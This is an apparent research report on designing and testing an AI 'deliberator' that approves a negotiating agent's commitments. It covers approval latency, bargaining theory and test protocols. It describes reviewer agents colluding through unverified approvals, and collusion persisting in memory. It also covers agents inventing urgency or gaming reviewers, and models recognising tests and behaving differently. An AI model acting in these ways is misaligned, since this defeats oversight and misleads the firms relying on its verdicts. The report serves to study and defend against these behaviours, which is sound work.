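| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
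| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10-point penalty for each unverified approval cancelled everything an agent could earn by approving correctly, so rejecting was now the better choice no matter how often the other agent's work was right. Most pairs kept approving anyway. An audit message naming the violation had a large effect on only one model. Incentives that would have prevented the habit of approving without verification did not reliably end it once it had formed.

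Replacing one agent was less effective than the table suggests. When the reward was stopped, the new agent always rejected, so the pair never jointly approved. But the remaining agent still gave unverified approvals in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the new agent learned to approve too. Even when the new agent was a different model from the one it replaced, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

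The agents' habit of colluding was stored in their memory, and erasing only part of that memory often left the habit intact. After the reward had stopped, Cahyono removed one part at a time: the past messages, the private notes or the stated reasons for earlier verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped colluding completely when the past messages were removed. DeepSeek colluded in at least 99% of episodes whichever part was missing.

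Repairing the communication channel worked at once. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Reviewers with a history of collusion approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, and reviewers with no memory approved none. This is much better than 15 of 28, perhaps because the models were different or the planted faults were easier to spot. Cahyono thinks it reasonable for agents to start accepting summaries when nobody can satisfy the rule, but is more troubled that they continue after the reward is gone. The practical lesson for Firm A is to test, before the system goes live, whether an honest deliberator can meet every evidence requirement. If the negotiation record is too long to read, the deliberator will learn to approve without reading it.

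These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. All the main results come from one kind of task, in which agents check code against a specification.

### From mutual review to one-way approval

At Firm A the deliberator reviews the agent, but the agent never reviews the deliberator. Neither study of the game tested this arrangement. It should prevent pacts that depend on exchanging approvals, such as the one a Gemini agent proposed to its partner in Cahyono's study: "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

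Drift doesn't require the models to exchange approvals. Luo and colleagues' proof concerns the points that a reviewer earns for its own verdicts, and it would hold even if nobody reviewed the reviewer's work. Their experiment with mixed pairs supports this, because the untrained reviewers began with no history and had partners that rarely approved anything in return, but still gave unverified approvals about as often as reviewers in untrained pairs. Cahyono's remaining colluders also kept approving the work of newcomers that always rejected theirs.

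One-way approval is more vulnerable in one respect, because a single approval opens Firm A's gate. Both studies count an episode as collusive only if both agents approve. A deliberator should therefore be judged by how often one reviewer approves without evidence, which is higher than the rate of joint approvals.

The feedback would also differ, because a reviewer in the game is told immediately when it rejects good work, while Firm A will seldom learn how a refused deal would have turned out. Its deliberator will therefore probably see fewer of its refusals contradicted. But the sales team might message the deliberator about every deal it blocks, and it might see reports that most approved deals went well. Both would push it toward approving more deals, so the firm should keep them out of its context.

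Giving the deliberator a fresh context for each proposal is probably also the best protection against drift. In Cahyono's experiments, agents without a history of rewarded approvals followed the rule. However, a deliberator with a fresh context cannot notice patterns across proposals, such as an agent that always submits late. A program should therefore keep a factual log of past commitments and supply it each time, without the reasons for earlier verdicts.

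The acting agent will still have a record of which arguments succeeded, so over many proposals it could learn to write cases that get approved, even without the deliberator's cooperation. This is another reason for the deliberator to reach a provisional verdict before it reads the agent's case.

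## The cost of waiting for approval

Approving each proposal takes time if the deliberator reads the whole negotiation record and writes a provisional verdict before considering the agent's case. Firm B's agent may make a binding commitment in the meantime. How much this harms Firm A depends on how long approval takes and how fast Firm B's agent acts.

### Where the time goes

Rule checks take almost no time. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, took at most 0.03 milliseconds to evaluate its policy and record a decision. A similar service in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) took a median of 53 milliseconds in the cloud, not counting the network trip. He and Yu's gate added 12.4 milliseconds in simulation.

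A model takes far longer to reach a verdict if it reasons first. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), the median time was 0.085 seconds for a one-token verdict and 8.9 seconds for a verdict with written reasoning, and one in twenty reasoned verdicts took more than 27 seconds. In *Decision Models* (2026), median times ranged from 0.07 seconds for a model with thinking switched off to 52 seconds for one that reasoned at length.

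Reviewers that look at one action in isolation are fairly quick. Fokou's language-model reviewer took a median of 2.1 seconds, and the one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) added 1.57 seconds to each step of an agent that took 3.75 seconds a step without it. Reviewers that investigate are much slower. The agent in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) looks up evidence before it judges a business account. Its reviews took 175 seconds on average, mostly because it called its tools one at a time. A deliberator that checks B's messages, the factory's capacity and the bank's limits would work similarly, so three minutes is a reasonable guess for Firm A.

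Running the look-ups in parallel would shorten the wait. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a system in which a model plans its tool calls and separate software runs the independent ones at the same time. Its fastest version was slightly slower than an ordinary agent on simple questions (3.9 seconds against 3.6) but about three times as fast on complex ones (9.5 seconds against 28.9).

*SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, rejects model reviewers almost entirely. It argues that a check should take no longer than the tool call it guards, and that asking another language model doubles the delay and is as unpredictable as the agent. It recommends fixed rules or simple classifiers instead. That is good advice for enforcing spending limits and lists of approved suppliers, but not for judging B's intentions. A delay of a few minutes also matters less for one large contract than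 for hundreds of small commands.

If a proposal goes to a person, the queue may take longer than the review. *SARC* uses a standard formula for requests that arrive at random. With one reviewer who can handle μ requests an hour and *a* requests arriving, the average wait before the review starts is

*W* = (*a*/μ) / (μ − *a*).

A reviewer who needs ten minutes per proposal can handle six an hour. If three arrive each hour, the average wait is 10 minutes; if five arrive, it is 50. Adding a second reviewer cuts the 50-minute wait to about 2 minutes. In *SARC*'s worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a human decision and is treated as refused if none comes. With one reviewer and five orders an hour, about 70% would time out before the reviewer opened them, or somewhat fewer if expired orders were removed from the queue.

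Requests to a model can also queue. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on a single processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, even though the server's total output tripled. Firm A should therefore measure its deliberator's speed at the busiest time of day.

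Each refusal adds another round of review. The deliberator in the earlier example misjudges a fifth of proposals, independently of the agent's errors, and refuses 26% of all proposals. If revised proposals are refused at the same rate, an approval takes 1.35 reviews on average, or about four minutes. With another minute for queues and rewriting, Firm A waits about five minutes.

OpenAI's coding agent has to stop after three refusals in a row, or ten in its last 50 reviews. Anthropic's limits are three in a row or 20 in total. Both companies' reviewers give reasons for refusing, and Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals. Guerin and Guerin's gate returns only a generic failure, so that the agent can't learn what the gate will allow. A reason from a short fixed list, such as "missing evidence" or "exposure too high",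 might save Firm A a round of review without teaching the agent much about how to get approval.

### What five minutes cost

Let *r* be the rate at which B binds itself, per minute. The chance that it has done so within *t* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*). If B binds itself first, Firm A's share falls from 50 to 30, so the expected cost of waiting is

20(1 − *e*^(−*rt*)).

Suppose that signing at once carries a 10% chance of a clash in which Firm A loses its 50, and that deliberation averts 60% of clashes. Deliberation then saves A an expected 0.1 × 50 × 0.6 = 3. If *r* is 0.02, B has a 9.5% chance of binding itself within five minutes. Waiting that long loses A an expected 1.9, so deliberating leaves it ahead by 1.1. The expected loss from waiting reaches 3 when *t* = −ln(1 − 3/20) / *r*, or about 8 minutes.

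| B's rate per minute | Average time until B binds itself | Cost of a five-minute wait | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.2 | 81 minutes |
| 0.02 | 50 minutes | 1.9 | 8 minutes |
| 0.2 | 5 minutes | 12.6 | 49 seconds |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 20.0 | 5 seconds |

The calculation slightly overstates the downside of deliberation. It omits the case where B commits first and A sees it, so A can yield and no clash is possible. Including this case raises the break-even point from 8 minutes to 9.

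A more important simplification is the fixed 10% chance of a clash. A fast rival is also more likely to have already committed without A's knowledge. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and news of a commitment takes five minutes to reach A. The chance that B has already committed unseen is then 63%, which makes deliberation worth 19 instead of 3, more than the 12.6 lost by waiting five minutes. A fast rival therefore rules out long deliberation only if Firm A can see B's commitments almost immediately.

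Because the gate treats a missing verdict as a refusal, a tight time limit may discard the most valuable verdicts. Barazandeh and Lundell's team tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated decisions about whether to accept or reject laboratory samples, where they could calculate each answer's exact value. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers in thinking mode arrived in time. These were worth 0.05 more than a rejection on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.25 more. In 96% of the answers that arrived in time, the model had not reasoned at all.

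The late cases may have been a different kind of case, so the experiment doesn't prove that the extra thinking created the extra value. Still, a firm that judged its deliberator only by the average quality of its verdicts and the share that met the deadline would overestimate its contribution. Barazandeh and colleagues recommend scoring the action the system finally takes.

### Whether a slow negotiator is a weak one

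A delay is worse for Firm A if B knows about it. In the original game, B gains by binding itself to 70 only if the chance that Firm A does the same is below 0.4. If B knows that Firm A can't sign anything for the next five minutes, that chance is close to zero. Firm A's notice to B should therefore not state how long approval takes.

Lacking authority can also help a negotiator. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a negotiator who can't concede is hard to pressure. If a legislature has fixed its government's position by law and won't meet in time to change it, foreign governments gain nothing by pressing its negotiators for more.

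Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) develops this idea for treaties, which diplomats negotiate abroad and legislatures must approve at home. Putnam calls the set of deals that the legislature would approve a win-set. Suppose each firm would approve any deal that gives it at least 40 of the 100. A's share can then be from 40 to 60. If A's board will approve nothing below 55, and B knows this, the range narrows to 55 to 60, which suits A. But if B's board also requires at least 55, no deal is possible.

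Putnam also warns that a negotiator may agree to a deal in good faith and then fail to win approval for it. If the deliberator refused a quarter of the deals A's agent reached, B might demand better terms to make up for the risk, or look for another partner.

An ordinary deliberator mostly slows Firm A's demands and does little to stop it from accepting a bad offer. If Firm B binds itself to demanding 70, A's agent must ask permission to accept the remaining 30. A sensible deliberator will approve, because 30 is better than nothing, and B can foresee this. To gain the bargaining advantage Schelling described, A needs a minimum that neither its agent nor the deliberator can lower during the talks. That minimum is itself a binding commitment and can clash with B's, so the deliberator should examine it before the talks begin.

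B must also learn of the minimum, and believe it, before it binds itself. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) analyses games in which one player moves first and the other observes the move with a small chance of error. If neither player randomises, the first mover's advantage disappears, however small the error. The second player already expects a particular move and dismisses any other observation as a mistake, so the first player gains nothing by making a different move.

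Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1997 that if the players can randomise, there is also an equilibrium in which the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage when errors are rare. Bagwell's result therefore shows that relying on doubtful signals is risky, but it doesn't prove that they are worthless. This risk is another reason to give B a signature that its software can check.

B's commitments, too, help B only if A finds out about them. If A's agent announced that it wouldn't read messages until the deliberator had finished, B would have less reason to hurry. But if B committed anyway, A might sign an incompatible demand without knowing about B's commitment.

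### Shortening the wait

The agent spends less time waiting during the talks if the deliberator approves a policy beforehand. The policy might let the agent bind the firm to 50 if B has demanded more than 60 and sent a message in the past ten minutes. The gate can check both conditions in milliseconds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar method, which stores decisions about familiar combinations of agent, tool and permission and discards them when circumstances change.

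A policy covers only the situations its author foresaw, and an agent that wants to use it has a reason to describe a new situation as a familiar one. The author also has less information when deciding in advance. If B learns the policy, it can demand exactly 60.

Another option is to match the depth of review to the stakes. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which only 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. In *Decision Models*, a model that chose when to think took a median of 0.12 seconds per request, although one request in twenty took more than 8.6 seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which sending human reviewers only selected actions, rather than every action, raised the detection rate by about 15%.

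This depends on sorting the proposals correctly. An agent can make an important commitment look minor, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker could overload the reviewer with borderline cases. B's agent could do this by making dozens of unusual offers. A contract's size doesn't by itself justify a longer wait in a race, because the break-even point would still be 8 minutes if every amount in the timing calculation were ten times as large.

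Firm A could also let its agent make offers immediately and withdraw them if the deliberator objects. This keeps the talks moving but doesn't help A win a race, because B has no reason to yield to a demand that A can take back. A commitment that expires, such as "70 or no deal until noon", is firmer. It limits the damage from a clash to one morning, but B may wait until noon.

Finally, the two firms could agree that a commitment takes effect only ten minutes after it is announced. Neither would then be at a disadvantage for deliberating. In 1913 and 1914, US secretary of state William Jennings Bryan negotiated about thirty treaties on a similar principle, in which countries promised not to go to war over a dispute while a commission investigated it for up to a year. But a waiting period restrains only those who accept it, and Germany never signed one of these treaties. A firm could also still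 bind itself secretly. A trading platform could enforce the delay by rejecting signatures made before the ten minutes were up, but only for commitments made on the platform.

### Approvals overtaken by events

An approval can be right when the deliberator gives it but wrong by the time the gate acts on it. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured this in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Of the actions that met a fixed requirement when approved, between 3.4% and 24.7% no longer met it eight simulation steps later.

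Shraga and colleagues give each approval its own lifetime, calculated by dividing the gap between the current estimate and the limit by the estimate's recent speed of change. Suppose the deliberator approves "70 or no deal" because it estimates a 0.25 chance that B is binding itself, and the limit is 0.4. If the estimate has been moving by 0.03 a minute, the approval lasts (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.03 = 5 minutes. In the simulations, this method reduced the share of approvals that went out of date to between 0% and 1.8%. They compared performance only in the sensor network, where this method caused no loss but a fixed expiry time made the system perform noticeably worse.

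The method assumes gradual change. B can go from flexible to committed in an instant, so the gate's final recheck is still necessary.

That recheck has to cover the right facts. In a test described in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), a system acting on an old approval checked the user, the file and the permission, but not whether the file had changed, so it overwrote a newer version. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) takes the strict approach of cancelling an approval whenever the relevant state changes. But Zheng, Long and Yao point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) that many changes are harmless, and that a check can be limited to the facts that make the action safe. A message from B about delivery dates needn't cancel Firm A's approval, but one announcing a final demand should.

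One approval can also invalidate another. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team close to its spending limit. While one operation waits for a person's approval, another uses up the remaining budget, so the system has to check the total again when the person answers. If two of Firm A's agents are negotiating to sell the same factory capacity, the gate could reserve the capacity for one proposal while the deliberator considers it.

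A short gap remains between the last check and the signature, when conditions can still change. Firm A can eliminate this gap for its own records by checking and updating them in a single step that nothing can interrupt. It can't do this for Firm B's actions, but a shared trading platform could, by accepting A's commitment only if B had not already posted one.

### Urgency invented by the agent

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a gate without exceptions can be unsafe when waiting is riskier than acting. An emergency route would solve this, but an agent could easily use it to avoid deliberation by claiming, for example, that an offer expires in ten minutes.

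The deliberator should take deadlines from B's messages or the trading platform, never from the agent's description. Withholding the agent's explanations from the deliberator, as Anthropic does, also keeps out the agent's false claims of urgency. B can invent deadlines too, in messages that really do come from B, so the emergency route should be open only to commitments that fit a policy the deliberator has already approved.

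### When commitments clash anyway

Even a careful deliberating model will sometimes approve a demand just as another party commits to an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash, without having to agree on what would be fair.

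One version is a renegotiation clause. Firm A would bind itself to "70 or no deal" with one exception. If B has made an incompatible commitment with a similar clause, each firm proposes a fallback and accepts it if the proposals match. If B has no such clause, A's demand stands. The fallback could give each firm the 30 it would have received by yielding. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues sets out conditions under which each party would choose to join an arrangement that leaves it no worse off than conceding fully.

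A less costly clash also makes binding more attractive, however. Let *x*, between 0 and 30, be what each firm receives after a clash, and *p* the chance that B binds itself. Binding earns A an average of 70(1 − *p*) + *xp*, and staying flexible earns 50 − 20*p*, so binding is better whenever

*p* < 20 / (50 − *x*).

Without a fallback, this again gives a threshold of 0.4. The next table shows each firm's average payoff if both still bind themselves 40% of the time, and if both adjust until neither gains by binding more or less often.

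| Payoff to each firm after a clash | Average, no change in behaviour | Average after both adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 45.2 | 36.7 |
| 30 | 46.8 | 30 |

The fallback helps both firms if they behave as before, but if they respond to it, they bind themselves more often, and in this simple game both end up worse off than with no fallback.

The Center recognises this risk and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured. It expects parties to join only if joining gives nobody a reason to demand more. It has two candidate conditions: that a party's demands don't depend on whether the other side joins, and that they don't depend on whether the party expects the other side to join. A separate deliberator could help meet them. Firm A could have one deliberator, unaware of any fallback, decide whether to bind the firm and to what demand. The firm would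 then add the clause.

The order of commitments may matter, because another kind of safe Pareto improvement arguably works only if the parties adopt it before any other bargaining commitment. The Center has also found informally that current models mostly reason poorly about these arrangements. Firm A should therefore have people write the clause before the talks instead of leaving it to the agent or the deliberator.

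## Testing whether the deliberation changes the outcome

Suppose that over six months, Firm A's deliberator has approved 95% of proposals, written two pages of reasoning on each and produced reports that the managers find convincing. A deliberator that decided every case before reasoning about it could have the same record. Firm A needs to check separately whether the verdict depends on the reasoning, whether the reasoning is good, and whether the verdict controls what the firm ends up committed to.

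*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much models relied on earlier steps that did not logically support their conclusions, and found no consistent relationship between this reliance and whether the answers were right.

### Why ordinary records prove little

A low approval rate is no more reassuring than a high one, because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every mistake. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review hardware designs, using 114 pairs of one correct and one faulty design. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of the faulty designs and rejected only 1.8% of the correct ones.

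Approval rates can also change when the quality of the proposals doesn't. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed recommendations that came with descriptions of the checks behind them, and some descriptions were more elaborate than others. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, however elaborate the description. But with more elaborate descriptions, the share of good recommendations that Qwen3-Next-80B rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The share changed much less for two Claude Opus models. A fall in Firm A's approval rate might therefore mean only that its agent has started writing longer proposals.

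Long reasoning is also weak evidence that deliberation changed the outcome. Mahmud told three models to trace each design step by step but still asked for the verdict first. Their responses became three times as long and slightly less accurate. Asking for the reason before the verdict, without the instruction to trace the design, raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. In 15 of the verdict-first responses, the model's reasoning reached the opposite conclusion from its verdict. Firm A's form should therefore put the verdict last.

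A fluent report can be wrong about why a proposal is bad. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real defect in only 41%. Having another model grade the reports may not help much. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that model judges agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators.

### Step 1: plant bad proposals

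Planted proposals can give the deliberator a reason to investigate, but here they are used for measurement, so they need to be hard enough that a weak deliberator would miss some. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to show which AI reviewers were better, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. The best reviewer then found 71. All the reviewers together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Some of Firm A's planted proposals should therefore leave something out, such as a right to cancel.

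The bad proposals used in the test should also resemble the agent's real mistakes. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). The best source is probably the agent's own bad proposals. Someone should check that they really are bad, because six of Mahmud's original 120 "faulty" designs worked correctly, and those six accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

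Firm A should mix in good proposals to measure false refusals. It should also separately count the refusals in which the deliberator identifies the real defect, since a deliberator can refuse a bad proposal for the wrong reason.

### Step 2: change one decisive fact

Next, Firm A should write pairs of proposals that differ in one decisive fact. In one version of "70 or no deal", B's agent sent a flexible reply five minutes ago. In the other, it has just bound itself to a demand of 60. A sound deliberator might approve the first but must refuse the second. The firm should give credit only when both verdicts are right, so that a deliberator that always approves or always refuses scores zero. GPT-4.1 judged 69.7% of Mahmud's designs correctly but got both halves right in only 40.4% of pairs.

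A change of verdict may also be random. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the model's majority verdict over 20 runs 92.5% of the time. At that rate, two runs on identical input could disagree up to 14% of the time. Firm A should run each version several times and check that the verdicts differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version.

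The test should also change details that ought not to matter. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 65 borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, each with three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The rate still rose by 29 points when they told the model not to rely on past decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the recorded decisions in this way.

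Past cases still affected the verdict when their decisions were left out. All six Claude and GPT models approved the new request less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. A borderline request may look weak beside a strong one. Firm A gives each fresh deliberator a log of past commitments, so it should swap some entries and check that the verdict stays the same.

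Firm A can test the deliberator's stated reasons in a similar way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edits a factor that may explain a model's behaviour and measures whether the behaviour changes. If the deliberator says it refused because B had been silent for an hour, Firm A can add a recent message from B and run the case again.

### Step 3: remove or replace the reasoning

The third test leaves the proposal alone and alters the reasoning before the deliberator gives its verdict.

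In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks and measured necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer.

| Model | Judging whether a review is positive | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
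| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Reasoning can be useful even when this figure is low. Kimi K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, though hardly any single sentence of the reasoning was essential.

A low figure can also result from having several good reasons. If a deliberator refuses an order because it exceeds the factory's capacity and because the price is too high, deleting either reason leaves the refusal in place. Two reasons are enough to produce this effect, although Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, arguing that it would take at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. Firm A should therefore also try removing all the reasoning at once.

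The test has two other weaknesses. The model sees the original question again, so it can work out the answer from scratch. Errors in reading the model's answers can also distort the results. A program that misread the answers initially put Claude Opus's necessity on a news-sorting task at 73%, but the corrected figure was 3.5%.

A September 2026 study, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by Jia and Mu, made it harder for the model to start again. They took questions the model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They counted the error as carried through if the final answer was now wrong. Reasoning that constrains the answer in this way is "load-bearing". The table shows how often errors carried through.

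| Task | Gemma 2 9B's normal accuracy | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (mostly recall) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the reasoning mattered more on tasks they found harder. The kind of alteration doesn't explain this, because when Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma's rate was still 3.9% on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. DeepSeek's model, which had special training in reasoning, usually recovered from the error, and its results followed difficulty less closely. The BIG-Bench Hard figures may be too high. Human checkers reviewing a random sample put Gemma's rate at 24% instead of the study's 44%, though this was still above the rates for the other two tasks.

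Individual steps also matter more when the evidence conflicts. In Basu and Chakraborty's artificial reviews, necessity for Claude Opus was 3% when a review contained one clear signal and 35% when it mixed praise and criticism.

Contested commitments involve conflicting evidence too, so a deliberator's reasoning will probably matter more for them than for routine orders. Firm A should test the two groups separately and worry mainly if verdicts in the contested group depend little on the reasoning. It shouldn't expect the same percentages, because neither study tested approvals of commitments and Jia and Mu's models had at most 9 billion parameters. When a verdict depends heavily on the reasoning, one mistaken step can also make it wrong.

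A test that deletes the reasoning can't show what the deliberator will do when its reasoning conflicts with the record. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) gave models evidence along with reasoning based on a different version of it. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence it was given in 24% of conflicts when it continued from the reasoning as its own, and in 78% when a separate call received the same reasoning as text. Yet deleting the reasoning reduced accuracy by the same amount in both set-ups.

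Firm A can run this test with its paired proposals by attaching the reasoning about a flexible B to the record in which B has bound itself. The deliberator should refuse. If it approves, it is relying on an outdated conclusion. The firm should arrange the calls as it does in the live system, because the arrangement affected the results so much. If the facts change during a real review, the deliberator should reason again from the start. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fresh reasoning corrected most conflicts, but an instruction to verify the old reasoning did not.

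### Step 4: compare it with a cheap reviewer

Firm A should give the same cases to a reviewer that doesn't deliberate, such as the same model restricted to a one-word verdict or a rule that refuses every demand above 60. If that reviewer does as well, deliberation is adding several minutes of waiting without improving the decisions. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97.4% of Mahmud's designs correctly both with and without extended thinking, whereas GPT-4.1 improved from 70% to 86% when it had to reason step by step before its verdict.

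Only the cases on which the two reviewers disagree help show which is better. Suppose the deliberator catches 270 of 300 bad proposals and the cheap reviewer catches 255. If the deliberator alone caught 25 and the cheap reviewer alone caught 10, an exact McNemar test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, yields *p* = 0.017. If the split were 45 to 30, the difference would still be 15 cases, but *p* would be about 0.11. The firm should compare false refusals the same way.

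### Step 5: check that refused commitments did not happen

For each refusal, Firm A should search its bank records, signature logs and outgoing messages for a similar deal with the same party, including deals made by the firm's other agents and smaller deals that add up to the refused one. The firm should also ask some counterparties what they think it has agreed to, because the gate's log won't include an email that B took as an acceptance.

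In a test environment with simulated counterparties, the firm can also change randomly chosen approvals to refusals. If the commitments go ahead anyway, the verdict doesn't control them.

The firm should count outcomes by deal, not by submission, because an agent may reword a refused proposal and try again. If a bad proposal has a 20% chance of approval each time and the verdicts are independent, it has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts. Unless the agent changes the text, resubmitting should help it much less than this. When Mahmud had three models review each design five times, all five verdicts agreed in 93% to 94% of cases.

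### How many cases the test needs

If the deliberator's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent bad proposals is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result still allows at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Planted cases | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
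| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 proposals that Firm A's agent makes each year are bad. A perfect result on 100 cases is compatible with about six false approvals a year, and a perfect result on 300 with about two. The larger test is also much more likely to reveal a problem. If the true miss rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no misses is 13% with 100 cases and 0.2% with 300.

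These limits assume that the cases are independent and representative of real proposals. If 300 cases are variations on 30 templates, and results within each template have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated judges makes them equivalent to about 55 independent cases, and the upper limit after a perfect result rises from 1% to 5.3%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a finding about planted defects in code review disappeared after a correction for this kind of grouping.

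A hard test case can provide more evidence than many ordinary ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test that an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. Passing it once is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary test cases, if an unsafe system fails those once in 1,000 times and a safe one half as often. Firm A should therefore include proposals that have fooled careless deliberators but not careful ones.

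### Why a predictable verdict can still rest on reasoning

Deliberation can still be useful when a probe predicts the verdict before the reasoning begins, because a good deliberator should often be predictable. For example, anyone can foresee that a deliberator that checks a factory's capacity will refuse an order for twice as many parts as the factory can use. Jia and Mu likewise point out that a model may ignore an altered reasoning step because it has already solved the problem internally.

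A more revealing test is to change the factory's capacity and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict changes with capacity but not when the written reasoning is removed, the deliberator is probably responding to the facts without using the text. Firm A could still rely on the verdicts, but it shouldn't treat the text as an explanation of them.

### When the deliberator recognises a test

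Suppose the deliberator recognises 80% of the planted proposals as tests and catches all of them, but misses 20% of the rest. The measured miss rate will be 4%, while the rate on real proposals is 20%. Adding more planted proposals of the same kind will make the 4% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 20%.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each proprietary family did best.

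It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% otherwise. This is only a correlation, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for such statements isn't enough to rule out that it recognised the test.

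Firm A should have its own agent write the planted proposals and send them through the usual channel, mixed with real ones. *EvalDetectBench* found that how much a record looked like a test depended partly on which model had written it, so proposals from another model might stand out. The firm can then ask a separate model to pick out the planted proposals. If that model does much better than chance, the deliberator may be able to spot them too.

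### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The deliberator approves planted bad proposals | It isn't investigating, or it lacks the evidence | Confirm that the full record reached it, then ask for specific facts from the record |
| It catches bad proposals but refuses many good ones | It is too strict, or it reacts to the style of the proposal | Shorten the agent's text and rerun the same cases |
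| It refuses bad proposals but names the wrong defect | It is generally suspicious | Correct the defect it named and see whether the verdict changes |
| It gives both halves of a pair the same verdict | It decided early, or it overlooked the decisive fact | Ask it to state that fact before giving a verdict |
| Its verdict changes with an irrelevant detail | Past cases influence it, or its verdicts vary at random | Repeat the unchanged case, then alter the log of past commitments |
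| Its verdict stays the same without the reasoning | The case is easy, or the written reasoning is perfunctory | Repeat the test on contested proposals and compare the paired results |
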